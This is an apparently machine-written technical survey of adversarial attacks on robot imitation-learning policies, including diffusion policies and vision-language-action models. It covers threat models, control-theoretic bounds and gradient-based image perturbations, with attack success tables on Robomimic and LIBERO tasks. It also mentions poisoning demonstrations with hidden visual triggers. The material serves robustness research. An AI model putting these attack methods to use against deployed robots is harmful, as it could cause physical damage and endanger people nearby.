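# Adversarial robustness of robot imitation learning policies to sensor perturbations and physical attacks

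## Imitation policies and the points where an attacker can interfere

Imitation learning is a way to train robots from human demonstrations. People carry out a task, usually by steering the robot remotely, and a neural network learns to produce similar movements from similar sensor readings. The learned function from readings to actions is called an imitation policy. A policy can fail by accident, for instance when the lighting changes, or because of a deliberate attack. An attacker may falsify the sensor readings or change the robot's physical surroundings, which the sensors then record accurately. Researchers in adversarial robustness measure how well policies withstand both kinds of attack and look for ways to improve them.

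### Learning to move a can

In Can, a task from the Robomimic benchmark, a robot arm has to move a soda can from a random spot in a large bin to a smaller bin. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) recorded one experienced operator doing this 200 times in simulation. The operator controlled the arm with a smartphone while watching a video stream. An average run lasted 116 time steps, or about six seconds. The recording contains an observation and an action for each step. The observation consists of images from a front camera and a wrist camera, plus the position of the gripper and its fingers. The action is seven numbers: three for moving the gripper, three for rotating it and one for opening or closing the fingers.

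Behaviour cloning turns these 23,000 or so pairs into a supervised learning problem. In its simplest form, training looks for the network weights $\theta$ that minimise the average squared distance between the policy's action and the operator's:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\,\|\pi_\theta(o)-a\|^2$$

Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $o$ an observation, $a$ the demonstrated action and $\pi_\theta$ the policy. The formula has no term for whether the can reaches the right bin. Training rewards the network only for moving as the operator did, and the can ends up in the right bin if the imitation is good enough.

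In operation, the policy issues 20 actions a second, and a conventional controller converts them into joint torques, which it updates 500 times a second. As the arm moves, the cameras take new images and the policy responds to them. Engineers call this closed-loop operation. The training observations came from a fixed file, but in operation the policy's own actions determine its next observations, so one error can lead to a view that no demonstration contains, and then to a larger error. The loop can also correct errors, because the next unaltered image shows where the arm actually is.

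Prediction error on recorded data is therefore a rough guide to how well the robot will perform. Mandlekar and colleagues found that choosing the network with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations led to worse performance than choosing it by trial runs. Likewise, a robot may still put the can in the right bin even when an attack on the image greatly raises its prediction error.

### How the policies choose an action

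Direct regression, the version described above, outputs one action per observation. It has trouble where demonstrators disagreed. If some steered left around an obstacle and others steered right, the action with the smallest average squared error points straight at the obstacle.

Recurrent policies with a mixture output deal with part of this problem. They carry a memory from step to step and output several weighted Gaussian distributions over actions (five in the Robomimic experiments), from which the robot samples. The common version, LSTM-GMM, combines a long short-term memory network with a Gaussian mixture model. Mandlekar and colleagues reset the memory every ten steps, so a single false image could in principle influence up to half a second of movement.

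*Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (Florence, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) replaces the direct output of an action with a search. The network computes an energy $E(o,a)$ for any pair of observation and action, and training lowers the energy of actions the demonstrator took and raises it for others. To act, the robot looks for the action with the lowest energy, for example by sampling many candidates. This energy-based, or implicit, policy can jump from one good action to another as the observation changes, while a regression network passes through every value in between.

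*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced diffusion policies, which start from random noise in the shape of an action sequence. Given the camera images, a network estimates how much of the sequence is noise and subtracts it over several rounds until a usable movement remains. Ten rounds took about a tenth of a second in the paper's real-robot experiments. The robot carries out the first part of the sequence, then plans again from a new image. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of flow matching, a closely related method. Training mixes noise $\epsilon$ with a demonstrated action sequence $a$ as $(1-\tau)\epsilon+\tau a$, with $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and the network learns how to get from the noise to the actions. Both methods can turn the same image into different movements, depending on the starting noise,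 so an attacker needs a change that works for most starting points.

An action chunk is a short sequence of future actions that a policy predicts at once. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACT, a transformer policy that predicts the next $k$ target positions for the joints. This cuts the number of separate decisions in a task by a factor of $k$ and gives errors fewer chances to accumulate. In a refined version, the policy makes a new prediction at every step and averages all its predictions for the current moment, with weights that favour the older ones. If a robot executes a whole chunk before looking again, a single false image used to predict that chunk should affect all $k$ steps, whereas averaging should dilute its effect with predictions from unaltered images. VQ-BeT, another transformer policy, first compresses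 chunks into a small vocabulary of discrete codes and then predicts the codes.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are larger and take a written instruction as well as camera images. Developers usually start with a network pretrained on images and text, then train it further on robot demonstrations. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a VLA with a seven-billion-parameter base. The model divides each dimension of the action into 256 bins and predicts the bins one after another, much as a language model predicts words. *π0* (2024) describes a 3.3-billion-parameter model that takes the other common approach, in which a separate 300-million-parameter block, the action expert, generates continuous action chunks by flow matching.

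Lu and colleagues define a VLA as a model that maps past observations and an instruction to an action chunk, and a world action model as one that maps the same inputs to both an action chunk and the observations that should follow. Some world action models generate both jointly, while others first generate a video of the desired future and then infer the actions that would lead there. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial, also includes models that predict video only as an additional training task. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, experiments with Fast-WAM showed that video training can help even if the robot generates no video in operation, whereas Cosmos Policy uses its predictions at run time to compare candidate actions. This difference may matter for security, because a false image can corrupt a forecast only if the model makes forecasts at run time.

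### One control cycle and three ways into it

All of these robots go round the same cycle. Sensors turn the state of the world into readings, a data link carries the readings to the policy, the policy computes an action, the motors carry it out, and the world changes. In symbols, with $x_t$ for the state of the world at step $t$:

$$o_t = h(x_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t)$$

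The function $h$ stands for the sensors and $f$ for the physics of the robot and its surroundings.

A sensor attack alters the observation $o_t$ that the policy receives, either at the sensor or on the data link, and leaves the physical scene unchanged. An attacker could alter any reading, including those from the joints, but attacks on camera images are the best studied. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) attacked five types of behaviour-cloning policy by altering the camera images and left the readings of the robot's own position unchanged.

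An appearance attack enters one stage earlier. The attacker places a printed patch or a textured object in the scene, and an undisturbed camera records a misleading image. The pattern becomes part of the scene that $h$ turns into pixels, but $f$ stays the same.

Mechanical attacks change $f$ or the state $x_t$ itself. An attacker might move the can, make it heavier or more slippery, or push the arm. The camera images remain accurate but don't capture every change. An image shows that the can has moved, but not that it has doubled in weight. The fast controller below the policy responds to a push first and may absorb some of it before the policy receives its next image.

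Sensor attack, appearance attack and mechanical attack are this reference's own labels. Researchers often call both the second and third "physical", which hides an important difference. A printed patch, for example, is a physical object, but it affects the robot only through the camera. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) reasonably call their method a physical patch attack, since they print the patch and lay it under an object on the table. In their simulations, however, the patch is a flat square, 25 centimetres on a side, that cannot collide with anything, including the gripper. A real sheet of paper has a little thickness and friction, but these play no part in how the attack works.

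The distinction determines what the robot should do. Under a sensor or appearance attack, the right action is still the one the demonstrator would have taken, so a defence that restored the original image would solve the problem completely. If someone has moved the can, the old action is wrong and the image needs no restoring. The attacker may even have made the task impossible, for example by putting the can out of reach, in which case we learn nothing about the policy from its failure.

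### What the attacker knows, wants and may change

Kalra, Patil and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the policy's weights and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the output. A grey-box attacker knows the type of policy and its architecture, and prepares the attack on a stand-in trained with the same design. A black-box attacker knows neither the type nor the architecture, and typically prepares the attack on some other policy in the hope that it transfers. White-box access is plausible because developers often publish their weights. For three of their five policy types, Kalra and colleagues used networks that the Diffusion Policy developers had released.

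"Black-box" means only that the attacker does not know the policy. All five policy types in that comparison used the same kind of image encoder, so the unknown target policies were partly familiar to the attacker. Liu, Lin and colleagues optimised their patch on one world action model and used no weights or feedback from the other four policies they attacked, but they did have the simulator's camera parameters, its depth measurements and the starting positions of the objects.

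Goals vary too. An untargeted attack aims at failure of any sort. On camera images it usually means searching for a change $\delta$ that drives the policy's actions as far as possible from the demonstrated ones:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\big[L(\pi(o+\delta),a)\big]$$

The loss $L$ is the one the policy was trained to minimise, so its formula depends on the policy type. A universal perturbation is a single $\delta$ that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every image. A targeted attack aims to cause either a particular wrong action, such as opening the gripper too early, or any kind of failure in handling a particular object. For example, the patch of Liu, Lin and colleagues is meant to make the robot mishandle whichever object is on top of it.

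The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change that the attacker may make to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Kalra and colleagues mostly used 0.0625, a sixteenth of the full range. They also tried budgets up to 0.125 and report that the changes become easier to see as the budget grows. Each of the two cameras delivers 84 by 84 pixels in three colours, and the attacker may adjust all 42,336 values separately. A patch is limited by its size and position rather than by how much it changes each pixel. For mechanical attacks the natural limits are centimetres, kilograms or newtons. These units can't be converted into pixel budgets, so if a policy survives a budget of 0.0625 but fails when someone moves the can by five centimetres, we can't conclude that it is more robust to one kind of attack than to the other.

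All these attacks target a trained policy while the robot is running. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) instead examines poisoned demonstrations, where the attacker hides a visual trigger in the training data and exploits it later.

### The benchmarks and the success rate

Much of the evidence comes from two sets of simulated tasks, Robomimic and LIBERO. Attack studies mainly use Robomimic's Lift, Can and Square tasks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built LIBERO to study whether robots can learn new tasks without losing old ones. It has 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and its written instructions for every task make it suitable for VLAs. Attack studies generally use four LIBERO suites of ten tasks each.

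| Benchmark | Task or suite | What the robot has to do | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robomimic | Lift | Raise a small cube from a table | Position of the cube, within a small area |
| Robomimic | Can | Move a soda can from a large bin to a smaller one | Position of the can, anywhere in the large bin |
| Robomimic | Square | Fit a square nut over an upright rod | Position of the nut |
| LIBERO | Spatial | Put one of two identical bowls on a plate | Which bowl, identified by its location |
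| LIBERO | Object | Put a named grocery item in a basket | The item, such as ketchup or butter |
| LIBERO | Goal | Do one of ten things in the same scene, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove | The goal |
| LIBERO | Long (also LIBERO-10) | Complete a longer task, in some cases with two objects to move | Objects, layout and goal together |

Imprecise movements can still succeed at Lift but not at Square. Errors have more time to build up in the Long suite, where *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) allowed runs of up to 4,000 simulator steps, compared with 1,000 in the other suites.

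The usual measure is the task success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the task. In LIBERO the simulator decides this from the actual state of the scene, using conditions such as "the ketchup is in the basket", so altering the camera images that the policy receives does not affect the scoring. The success rate under attack is informative only when compared with the rate without an attack. In tests by Kalra, Patil and colleagues, the diffusion policy completed 97% of unattacked Can trials and the implicit policy 2%. An attack can hardly lower the implicit policy's rate, so a small drop would not show that the policy is robust. Success rates without an attack also differ between papers for methods that look the same. Direct regression completed 76% of Can trials in the same tests, while Mandlekar and colleagues report 97.3% for their plain behaviour-cloning policy, which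 used a mixture output and for which they counted the best network from each training run.

LIBERO has less of this problem, since the five policies that Liu, Lin and colleagues tested all averaged between 93% and 99% success before the attack. The researchers ran 100 trials per suite for each policy and condition. If the true success rate is near one half, the standard error is about five percentage points, so a difference of that size between two attacks on a single suite may be due to chance.

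## Mathematical analysis of false readings and real disturbances

A false reading harms a robot only through the actions that follow from it, whereas a push acts on the world directly. In the notation of the control cycle, a sensor attack adds an error $\delta_t$ to the observation and leaves the physics as it was:

$$a_t=\pi(o_t+\delta_t),\qquad x_{t+1}=f(x_t,a_t)$$

In a mechanical attack the readings are honest, and a disturbance $w_t$ enters the next state:

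$$a_t=\pi(o_t),\qquad x_{t+1}=f(x_t,a_t)+w_t$$

A single push is a large $w_t$ at one step. If someone swaps the can for a heavier one, $w_t$ at every step is the difference between how the heavy can moves and how the normal one would have moved. Appearance attacks follow the sensor equation but give the attacker less freedom, because $\delta_t$ depends on how the pattern looks from the camera's position.

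### Attacks as decision problems

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where policies learn from rewards instead of demonstrations, have studied close relatives of both equations. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which an adversary replaces the true state $s$ with another state $\nu(s)$ from a permitted set, such as all positions within the sensor's margin of error. The policy chooses its action for $\nu(s)$, but the next state depends on the true state $s$ and that action. The paper contrasts this with robust Markov decision processes, which suit changes in mass or length. There, the policy receives the true state, but the environment responds in the worst way that a given set of physical models allows. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on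 State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing the two, since researchers use the term "robust reinforcement learning" for both.

For a fixed policy, finding the worst sensor attack is a planning problem, because that attack may cause a small error now to set up a disastrous one later. Zhang, Chen and colleagues solve it with a Bellman equation, which computes the long-run value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. An attacker who only maximises the average action error on recorded data misses these multi-step attacks, so a policy that withstands such an attacker may still fail against one who plans ahead.

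*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) models disturbances as changes to the robot's action. In one version, an adversary takes over with probability $\alpha$ at each step and carries out the worst possible action, which resembles a sudden push. In the other, the robot always carries out the blend $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a$ of its own action and the adversary's, which resembles a constant force or extra weight. In both versions, the adversary can do only what the motors could have done, so it can shove the arm but can't move the can while the gripper is somewhere else. The free disturbance $w_t$ can represent both a shove to the arm and a change in the can's position.

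### A ball on a domed tray

Suppose a robot has to keep a ball at the centre of a slightly domed tray by tilting it. Let $x$ be the ball's distance from the centre in centimetres, and ignore its speed. Left alone, the ball rolls outwards and its error grows by 10% per step. The demonstrator always corrected by 0.6 times the distance, and the policy has learned to do the same with its sensor reading:

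$$x_{t+1}=1.1\,x_t+u_t,\qquad u_t=-0.6\times\text{reading}$$

With accurate readings, $x_{t+1}=0.5\,x_t$, so the error halves at every step. If an attacker adds 1 cm to every reading, the loop becomes $x_{t+1}=0.5\,x_t-0.6$. It settles where $x=0.5x-0.6$, at a true error of −1.2 cm, and the sensor then shows −0.2 cm.

Suppose also that all the demonstrations stayed within 2 cm of the centre and that the policy outputs zero for any reading outside that range. The policy then recovers from a 1 cm push but not from a 3 cm push.

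| Step | True error with 1 cm bias | Reading with 1 cm bias | Error after 1 cm push | Error after 3 cm push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | −0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 3.30 |
| 2 | −0.90 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 3.63 |
| 3 | −1.05 | −0.05 | 0.13 | 3.99 |
| Long run | −1.20 | −0.20 | 0 | Ball rolls off |

An alarm triggered by large readings would catch the 3 cm push but miss the bias once the loop had settled. A better detector compares each reading with the one that the physics predicts. When the bias begins, the reading jumps by 1 cm, as it would after a push. After that, each reading is 0.1 cm lower than the predicted value, $1.1\times\text{previous reading}+u$. The detector can pick up this difference only if its model of the tray is accurate and the sensor noise is small. On a flat tray, where the factor is 1 instead of 1.1, there is no discrepancy after the initial jump.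 The readings return to zero as if the robot had corrected a real push, while the ball sits 1 cm off centre.

A real push of 1 cm followed by a steady force of −0.1 cm per step would produce the same readings on the domed tray as the bias does. Real disturbances can reproduce any sequence of false readings, since we can always choose $w_t$ to match it. The robot therefore can't tell from the readings alone which attack is under way. It needs either an assumption about which disturbances are plausible or a second sensor that the attacker doesn't control. In this example, the second sensor would read −1.2 cm while the first reads −0.2 cm.

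If the robot treats a real 1 cm push as a false reading and stops correcting, the ball leaves the demonstrated range after eight steps. If it treats the bias as a push, it keeps correcting and holds the ball in the wrong place.

Recovery also differs. Once the 1 cm bias stops, the true error of −1.2 cm halves at each step without intervention. But an attacker could slowly raise the bias to 9 cm. The ball would then sit at −10.8 cm while the sensor showed −1.8 cm, still within the demonstrated range. When the attack ends, the reading jumps to −10.8 cm, the policy outputs zero and the ball rolls off. Restoring the sensor therefore doesn't always undo the physical effects of a sensor attack.

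### How much a Lipschitz constant can promise

A policy has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. For a sensor attack this gives an immediate limit on the error in each action:

$$\|\pi(o+\delta)-\pi(o)\|\le L\,\|\delta\|$$

Within the demonstrated range, the ball policy has $L=0.6$, so a 1 cm bias shifts each action by 0.6 cm. The loop halves the effect of earlier errors at each step, so the total effect is $0.6+0.3+0.15+\dots=1.2$ cm. This total depends on how strongly the policy reacts to the bias and how quickly the loop reduces the effect of earlier errors.

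Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, proved a general result of this form. Suppose that readings err by at most $\Delta$ and that the learned policy differs from the expert's by at most $\eta$ throughout the demonstrated region. Then, in the long run, the distance between the robot's path and the expert's is at most a constant multiple of $L\Delta+\eta$. The result requires the expert to be stable and $L\Delta+\eta$ to be small enough that the robot stays inside the demonstrated region.

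One approach is to train policies with a small $L$. Al Makdah and colleagues tried this on a simulated vehicle whose expert controller had a Lipschitz constant of 0.51. A policy with $L$ limited to 1 copied the expert exactly, but it tracked the path less accurately when they falsified the readings. A policy with $L$ limited to 0.1 tracked the path worse even with accurate readings, and falsifying them made little further difference. They infer a possible trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

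A small $L$ can even reduce robustness on the domed tray. If the robot corrects by 0.2 times the reading instead of 0.6, each action error shrinks to a third, but the loop removes only 10% of the accumulated error per step. The same 1 cm bias then moves the ball to −2 cm instead of −1.2 cm. $L$ alone is therefore a poor measure of how a robot will behave under attack.

The training loss is even less informative about a push into states that no demonstration covers. A push changes the correct action, so the relevant error is the gap between the policy's action and the demonstrator's at the new position. With the ball at 3 cm, the demonstrator would correct by 1.8 cm, but the policy does nothing. The demonstrations don't include this position, so the loss has no term for the gap, and an otherwise identical policy that corrected properly at 3 cm would have the same loss.

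This policy breaks the Lipschitz condition because its output jumps to zero at 2 cm, but a policy that satisfies the condition can also fail. Suppose a policy matches the demonstrator up to 2 cm and then fades gradually to zero at 4 cm. It has $L=0.6$ everywhere, yet it loses the ball after any push beyond about 3.4 cm. If we also know how smooth the demonstrator's behaviour is, we can bound the policy's gap from the demonstrator near the demonstrations, but the bound loosens with distance and eventually becomes too loose to rule out failure.

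### Why small mistakes grow

A policy can also leave the demonstrated region through its own mistakes, without an attacker. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived the best-known bound on the damage. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in a state that the expert visits, and let each of the $T$ steps of a task cost between 0 and 1. The total expected cost $J$ then satisfies

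$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2p$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert. There are $T$ steps at which the first mistake can happen, each with probability at most $p$. After it, the policy may face situations unlike anything in its training data and go wrong at every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. Multiplying the three gives $T^2p$.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to problems in which the cost does grow quadratically with task length. They also show that the excess cost is at most $uTp$ if $p$ is the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches and the expert could repair any single wrong action at an extra cost of at most $u$. For a task of $T = 116$ steps, the average length of a Can demonstration, an error rate of 0.1% gives an excess of up to 13.5 under the quadratic bound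 and $0.116u$ under the linear one. At an error rate of 1%, the quadratic bound is uninformative because it exceeds 116, the largest possible cost.

The reasoning behind both bounds also applies to attacks, though neither bound was meant for them. A sensor attacker raises the error rate at moments they choose. A mechanical attacker can put the robot in an unfamiliar state with one push even if $p$ is zero, so a perfect score on held-out demonstrations doesn't protect against such a push.

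For robots, a further difficulty is that any difference in action counts as a mistake, even moving 3.01 cm instead of 3 cm. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which a learner can get within $1/n$ of an unknown function from $n$ exact examples, yet has zero probability of matching it exactly at a new point. The probability of a mistake is then $p=1$, which makes the quadratic bound useless. The performance guarantee of Zhang, Chen and colleagues for sensor attacks has the same weakness because it uses the total variation distance between action distributions. For a deterministic policy, this distance jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the action changes at all.

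### Stability and exponential growth

For continuous actions, the size of an error matters, along with what the physics does to it afterwards. Control theorists describe this by comparing two runs of the same system, with different starting states and different actions. The system is exponentially incrementally input-to-state stable if there are constants $C\ge1$ and $\rho<1$ such that

$$\|x_t-x'_t\|\le C\rho^{\,t-1}\|x_1-x'_1\|+C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|$$

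Old differences shrink by a factor of $\rho$ per step. The ball satisfies this with $C=1$ and $\rho=0.5$ when the demonstrator controls it, but not on its own, because its error then grows.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the learned policy keeps the system stable in this sense, its execution error is at most $\frac{C}{1-\rho}(2+L)$ times its total error on the expert's states. This factor doesn't grow with the length of the task. *TaSIL* (2022) takes a related approach, treating the learner's error as a disturbance to the expert's control loop. It needs only local stability, which *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023) describes as requiring only that the expert can correct small disturbances. A human demonstrator can realistically meet this condition, but it excludes large pushes by definition.

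However, a policy that imitates a stable expert isn't necessarily stable. In *Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control*, Pfrommer, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2024) state a guarantee that requires the policy to match both the expert's actions and how those actions change with the state. They also note that randomised smoothing, which averages a controller's output over noisy inputs, need not preserve stability.

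Simchowitz and colleagues prove lower bounds on how badly imitation can fail. In the system $x_{t+1}=\pm\rho x_t+u_t$, $\rho$ is now greater than 1 and the learner doesn't know the sign. A smooth policy behaves like $u=kx$ near zero, so the error is multiplied at each step by $k+\rho$ or $k-\rho$. Whatever $k$ is, at least one of these factors is larger than 1 in size, so the error grows for at least one of the signs. The learner could infer the sign from a correction in the demonstrations, but they contain no corrections if the expert never strays.

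The full proof uses pairs of systems that are stable both on their own and under their own expert. The two systems' demonstrations look identical, but a policy that fits the demonstrations destabilises at least one of the systems. For such problems, an algorithm can make the training error small. But if its policy is "simple", meaning that it is smooth, has no memory and adds at most random noise that doesn't depend on the state, the execution error grows at least like $1.05^H$ times the training error over $H$ steps, up to a cap. Over 116 steps this is a factor of about 290.

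If the system is unstable without the expert, the growth rate rises to $2^H$, again up to a cap, and no learning algorithm can avoid it using expert demonstrations alone. These worst-case results establish that such problems exist, but they don't establish that moving a can is one of them. The $2^H$ result also requires enough state dimensions, about 44 for a 116-step task, and a one-dimensional system like the ball can avoid it. Simple behaviour cloning also avoids the growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path.

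The $1.05^H$ result only partly covers modern policies, because action chunks give them a kind of memory and diffusion makes their randomness depend on the state. In simulations of the hard stable system by Simchowitz and colleagues, the errors of plain behaviour cloning compounded severely. Diffusion policies did better, and with chunks of actions the exponential growth disappeared. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain why chunking helps in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. While the robot executes a chunk without using new observations, the policy can't feed its errors back into the system, and stable physics lets old errors fade. Predicting a chunk but replanning at every step doesn't give the same guarantee. If the physics is unstable, chunking isn't enough and the demonstrations have to change too, for example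 by adding noise while the expert acts.

Long chunks can make attacks more damaging. If the ball policy plans eight steps at a time, a 1 cm push just after a reading grows to 2.14 cm before the next reading, which takes the ball out of the demonstrated range. A single false reading of 1 cm at the start of the chunk causes an error of the same size in the opposite direction. The policy would recover from either if it took a fresh reading at every step. On a tray where the ball rolls back to the centre by itself, both errors would fade during the chunk.

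Which case applies to a real robot depends on what we count as the system. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues point out that the fast controller below the policy stabilizes the gripper's position by continually pulling it towards its target. But the controller does not stabilize a can that has tipped over or slipped out of the fingers.

### Which assumptions fail for camera images

Nearly all of these results assume that the policy receives the complete state of the world. Al Makdah and colleagues model a reading as the true state plus an error. An image also omits speeds and anything behind another object, so two scenes that need different actions can look the same. Human demonstrators also violate the common assumption that the expert always takes the same action in the same state.

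Altered images also differ from false positions. In the state-adversarial model, the policy receives a wrong but possible state. An attacker who changes pixels individually can create an image that no arrangement of objects would produce, and the demonstrations contain no example of the right response to it. Even a policy that has learned to act correctly in every physical state could fail on such an image.

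The Lipschitz bound still holds for images but is hard to use. The two Robomimic cameras supply 42,336 values, and changing each by the full budget of 0.0625 gives a change with Euclidean length $0.0625\sqrt{42336}\approx12.9$. For the bound to keep the action error below 0.1, the policy would need an $L$ below about 0.008. Such a policy might react too weakly to a real movement of the can, which may alter only a few hundred pixels.

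Contact also undermines most of the guarantees, because they assume that a small change in action leads to a small change in the result. A gripper that closes a millimetre too far to the left may miss the can's rim or knock the can over. After that, even the demonstrator may be unable to recover, and the stability condition fails.

The negative results extend to policies that use images more readily than the positive ones do. If no algorithm can avoid exponential growth when it has the full state, replacing the state with images gives it no new information. The positive guarantees no longer apply once one of their conditions fails, though a policy without a guarantee may still work well in practice.

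## Simulation experiments that alter the camera image

Researchers test how a trained policy reacts to altered images in practice by searching for harmful changes and running the policy on them. A bound on the worst possible reaction doesn't provide this information. They work mostly in simulation, where they can add the change to each image just before the policy receives it.

### Early attacks on driving policies

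Some of the earliest experiments concerned cloned driving policies, which turn a view of the road into a steering command. Hall, Das and colleagues (2020) attacked such policies in *Studying Adversarial Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Dynamics*. *Adversarial Driving* (2021) describes two white-box targeted attacks on end-to-end driving models, which map images directly to control commands. *UniAda* (2026) introduced a universal perturbation that disturbs steering and acceleration together. On three driving systems, it caused steering errors 2.9 to 8.6 degrees larger than the closest competing attack did.

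In the driving tests in *AD$^2$* (2026), agents issued 20 control commands per second, and as few as two attacks per second could destabilise the car. A policy may correct a steering error when the next image arrives, but these results suggest that such corrections offer weak protection.

### How a gradient attack finds the change

Most attacks on robot arms use the same search, called projected gradient descent (PGD). A white-box attacker can compute the gradient $g$, the rate at which the policy's loss changes with each pixel value. A small change $\delta$ to the image changes the loss by about $g\cdot\delta$, so the attacker can raise this estimate most by moving every pixel value by the full budget $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Real networks aren't linear, so the attacker instead takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and clipping any change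 that exceeds the budget.

This also explains why random noise of the same size usually does little. Suppose that all $n$ pixel values affect the loss equally strongly. If each value is changed in the direction that raises the loss, the total increase is proportional to $n\varepsilon$. With random signs, most contributions cancel and the typical effect is proportional to $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. For the 42,336 values in the Robomimic images, the optimised change would be about 206 times as effective as random noise.

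For a universal perturbation, the search maximises the average loss over the demonstrations. An attacker can also run it separately for every image:

$$\max_{\|\delta_t\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\pi(o_t+\delta_t),a_t)$$

The per-image attacker has to compute each perturbation while the robot is moving. New images come without a demonstrated action, so the attacker usually uses the policy's action on the unaltered image as $a_t$. A universal perturbation takes longer to prepare but doesn't have to be recomputed while the robot is running. For a targeted attack of either kind, the attacker replaces the correct action with the desired wrong one and minimises the loss instead of maximising it.

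The loss depends on how the policy was trained:

| Policy type | Loss that an untargeted attacker raises |
|---|---|
| Direct regression | Squared distance between the policy's action and the demonstrated one |
| Recurrent mixture (LSTM-GMM) | $-\log\sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{N}(a;\mu_i,\Sigma_i)$, which is high when the mixture considers the demonstrated action unlikely |
| Implicit | $-\log\big(e^{-E(o+\delta,a)}/\sum_j e^{-E(o+\delta,a_j)}\big)$, which is high when sampled alternatives $a_j$ have lower energy than the demonstrated action |
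| Diffusion | Squared error in estimating the noise in an action sequence |
| VQ-BeT | Error in predicting the code of the demonstrated chunk, plus the error in a fine correction to it |

A higher loss doesn't always mean a worse movement. If the robot can pass an obstacle on either side, an attack that switches it from left to right greatly increases the squared distance but does no harm. In an earlier version of their paper, Kalra and colleagues attacked the implicit policy on each image separately by raising the energy of the correct action. But if the energies of all the other candidates rise by the same amount, the robot still picks the same action. A policy can therefore look robust because the attacker chose an unsuitable loss.

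### The denoising chain

Diffusion policies pose a practical problem for gradient attacks. They produce an action sequence in $K$ rounds, and the altered image enters every one of them:

$$a_{k-1}=R_k(a_k,\,o+\delta),\qquad k=K,\dots,1$$

Here $a_K$ is random noise and $a_0$ is the sequence the robot uses. To find out how a pixel affects $a_0$, the attacker has to trace its influence back through all the rounds. With 100 rounds and 50 PGD steps, that takes 5,000 passes through the network for each image.

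Chen, Xue and Chen (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, avoid the chain by attacking the network's training task. They take an action sequence $a$ that is known to be good, add noise $z$ of the strength used in a randomly chosen round $k$, and look for an image change that makes the network misjudge the noise:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{k,z}\,\big\|\hat z_\theta(a+z,\,k,\,o+\delta)-z\big\|^2$$

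Each step now needs only one round. The researchers compared this loss with two versions of the direct approach on Lift, using a budget of 0.03 and 50 runs per condition. Without an attack, the policy always succeeded.

| Method | Time per attack | Success, untargeted | Success, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient through the full chain | about 70 s | 100% | 52% |
| Gradient through a shortened chain of eight rounds | about 6 s | 90% | 24% |
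| One-round noise loss | 1.3–1.8 s | 62% | 2% |

The low-compute loss was also the most effective. Chen and colleagues suspect that the random sampling makes the final action a poor optimisation target. Even 1.3 seconds per image is slow, because a robot that issues 20 actions a second would take 26 in that time. A simulator can pause while the attack is computed, so these per-image results don't establish that the attack works in real time on comparable hardware. The universal version avoids this delay because it computes one perturbation in advance.

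The full results cover six tasks. In Push-T, a round tool pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, and the score is the share of the target that the block covers. Transport requires two arms to hand over a hammer, and in Tool Hang one arm assembles a stand and hangs a tool on it. These figures are for transformer-based diffusion policies trained on demonstrations by proficient operators, again with a budget of 0.03:

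| Condition | Push-T | Can | Lift | Square | Transport | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75% | 92% | 100% | 92% | 86% | 86% |
| Random noise | 66% | 88% | 100% | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| Universal, untargeted | 39% | 10% | 80% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Universal, targeted | 46% | 8% | 94% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Per image, untargeted | 19% | 2% | 62% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Per image, targeted | 10% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

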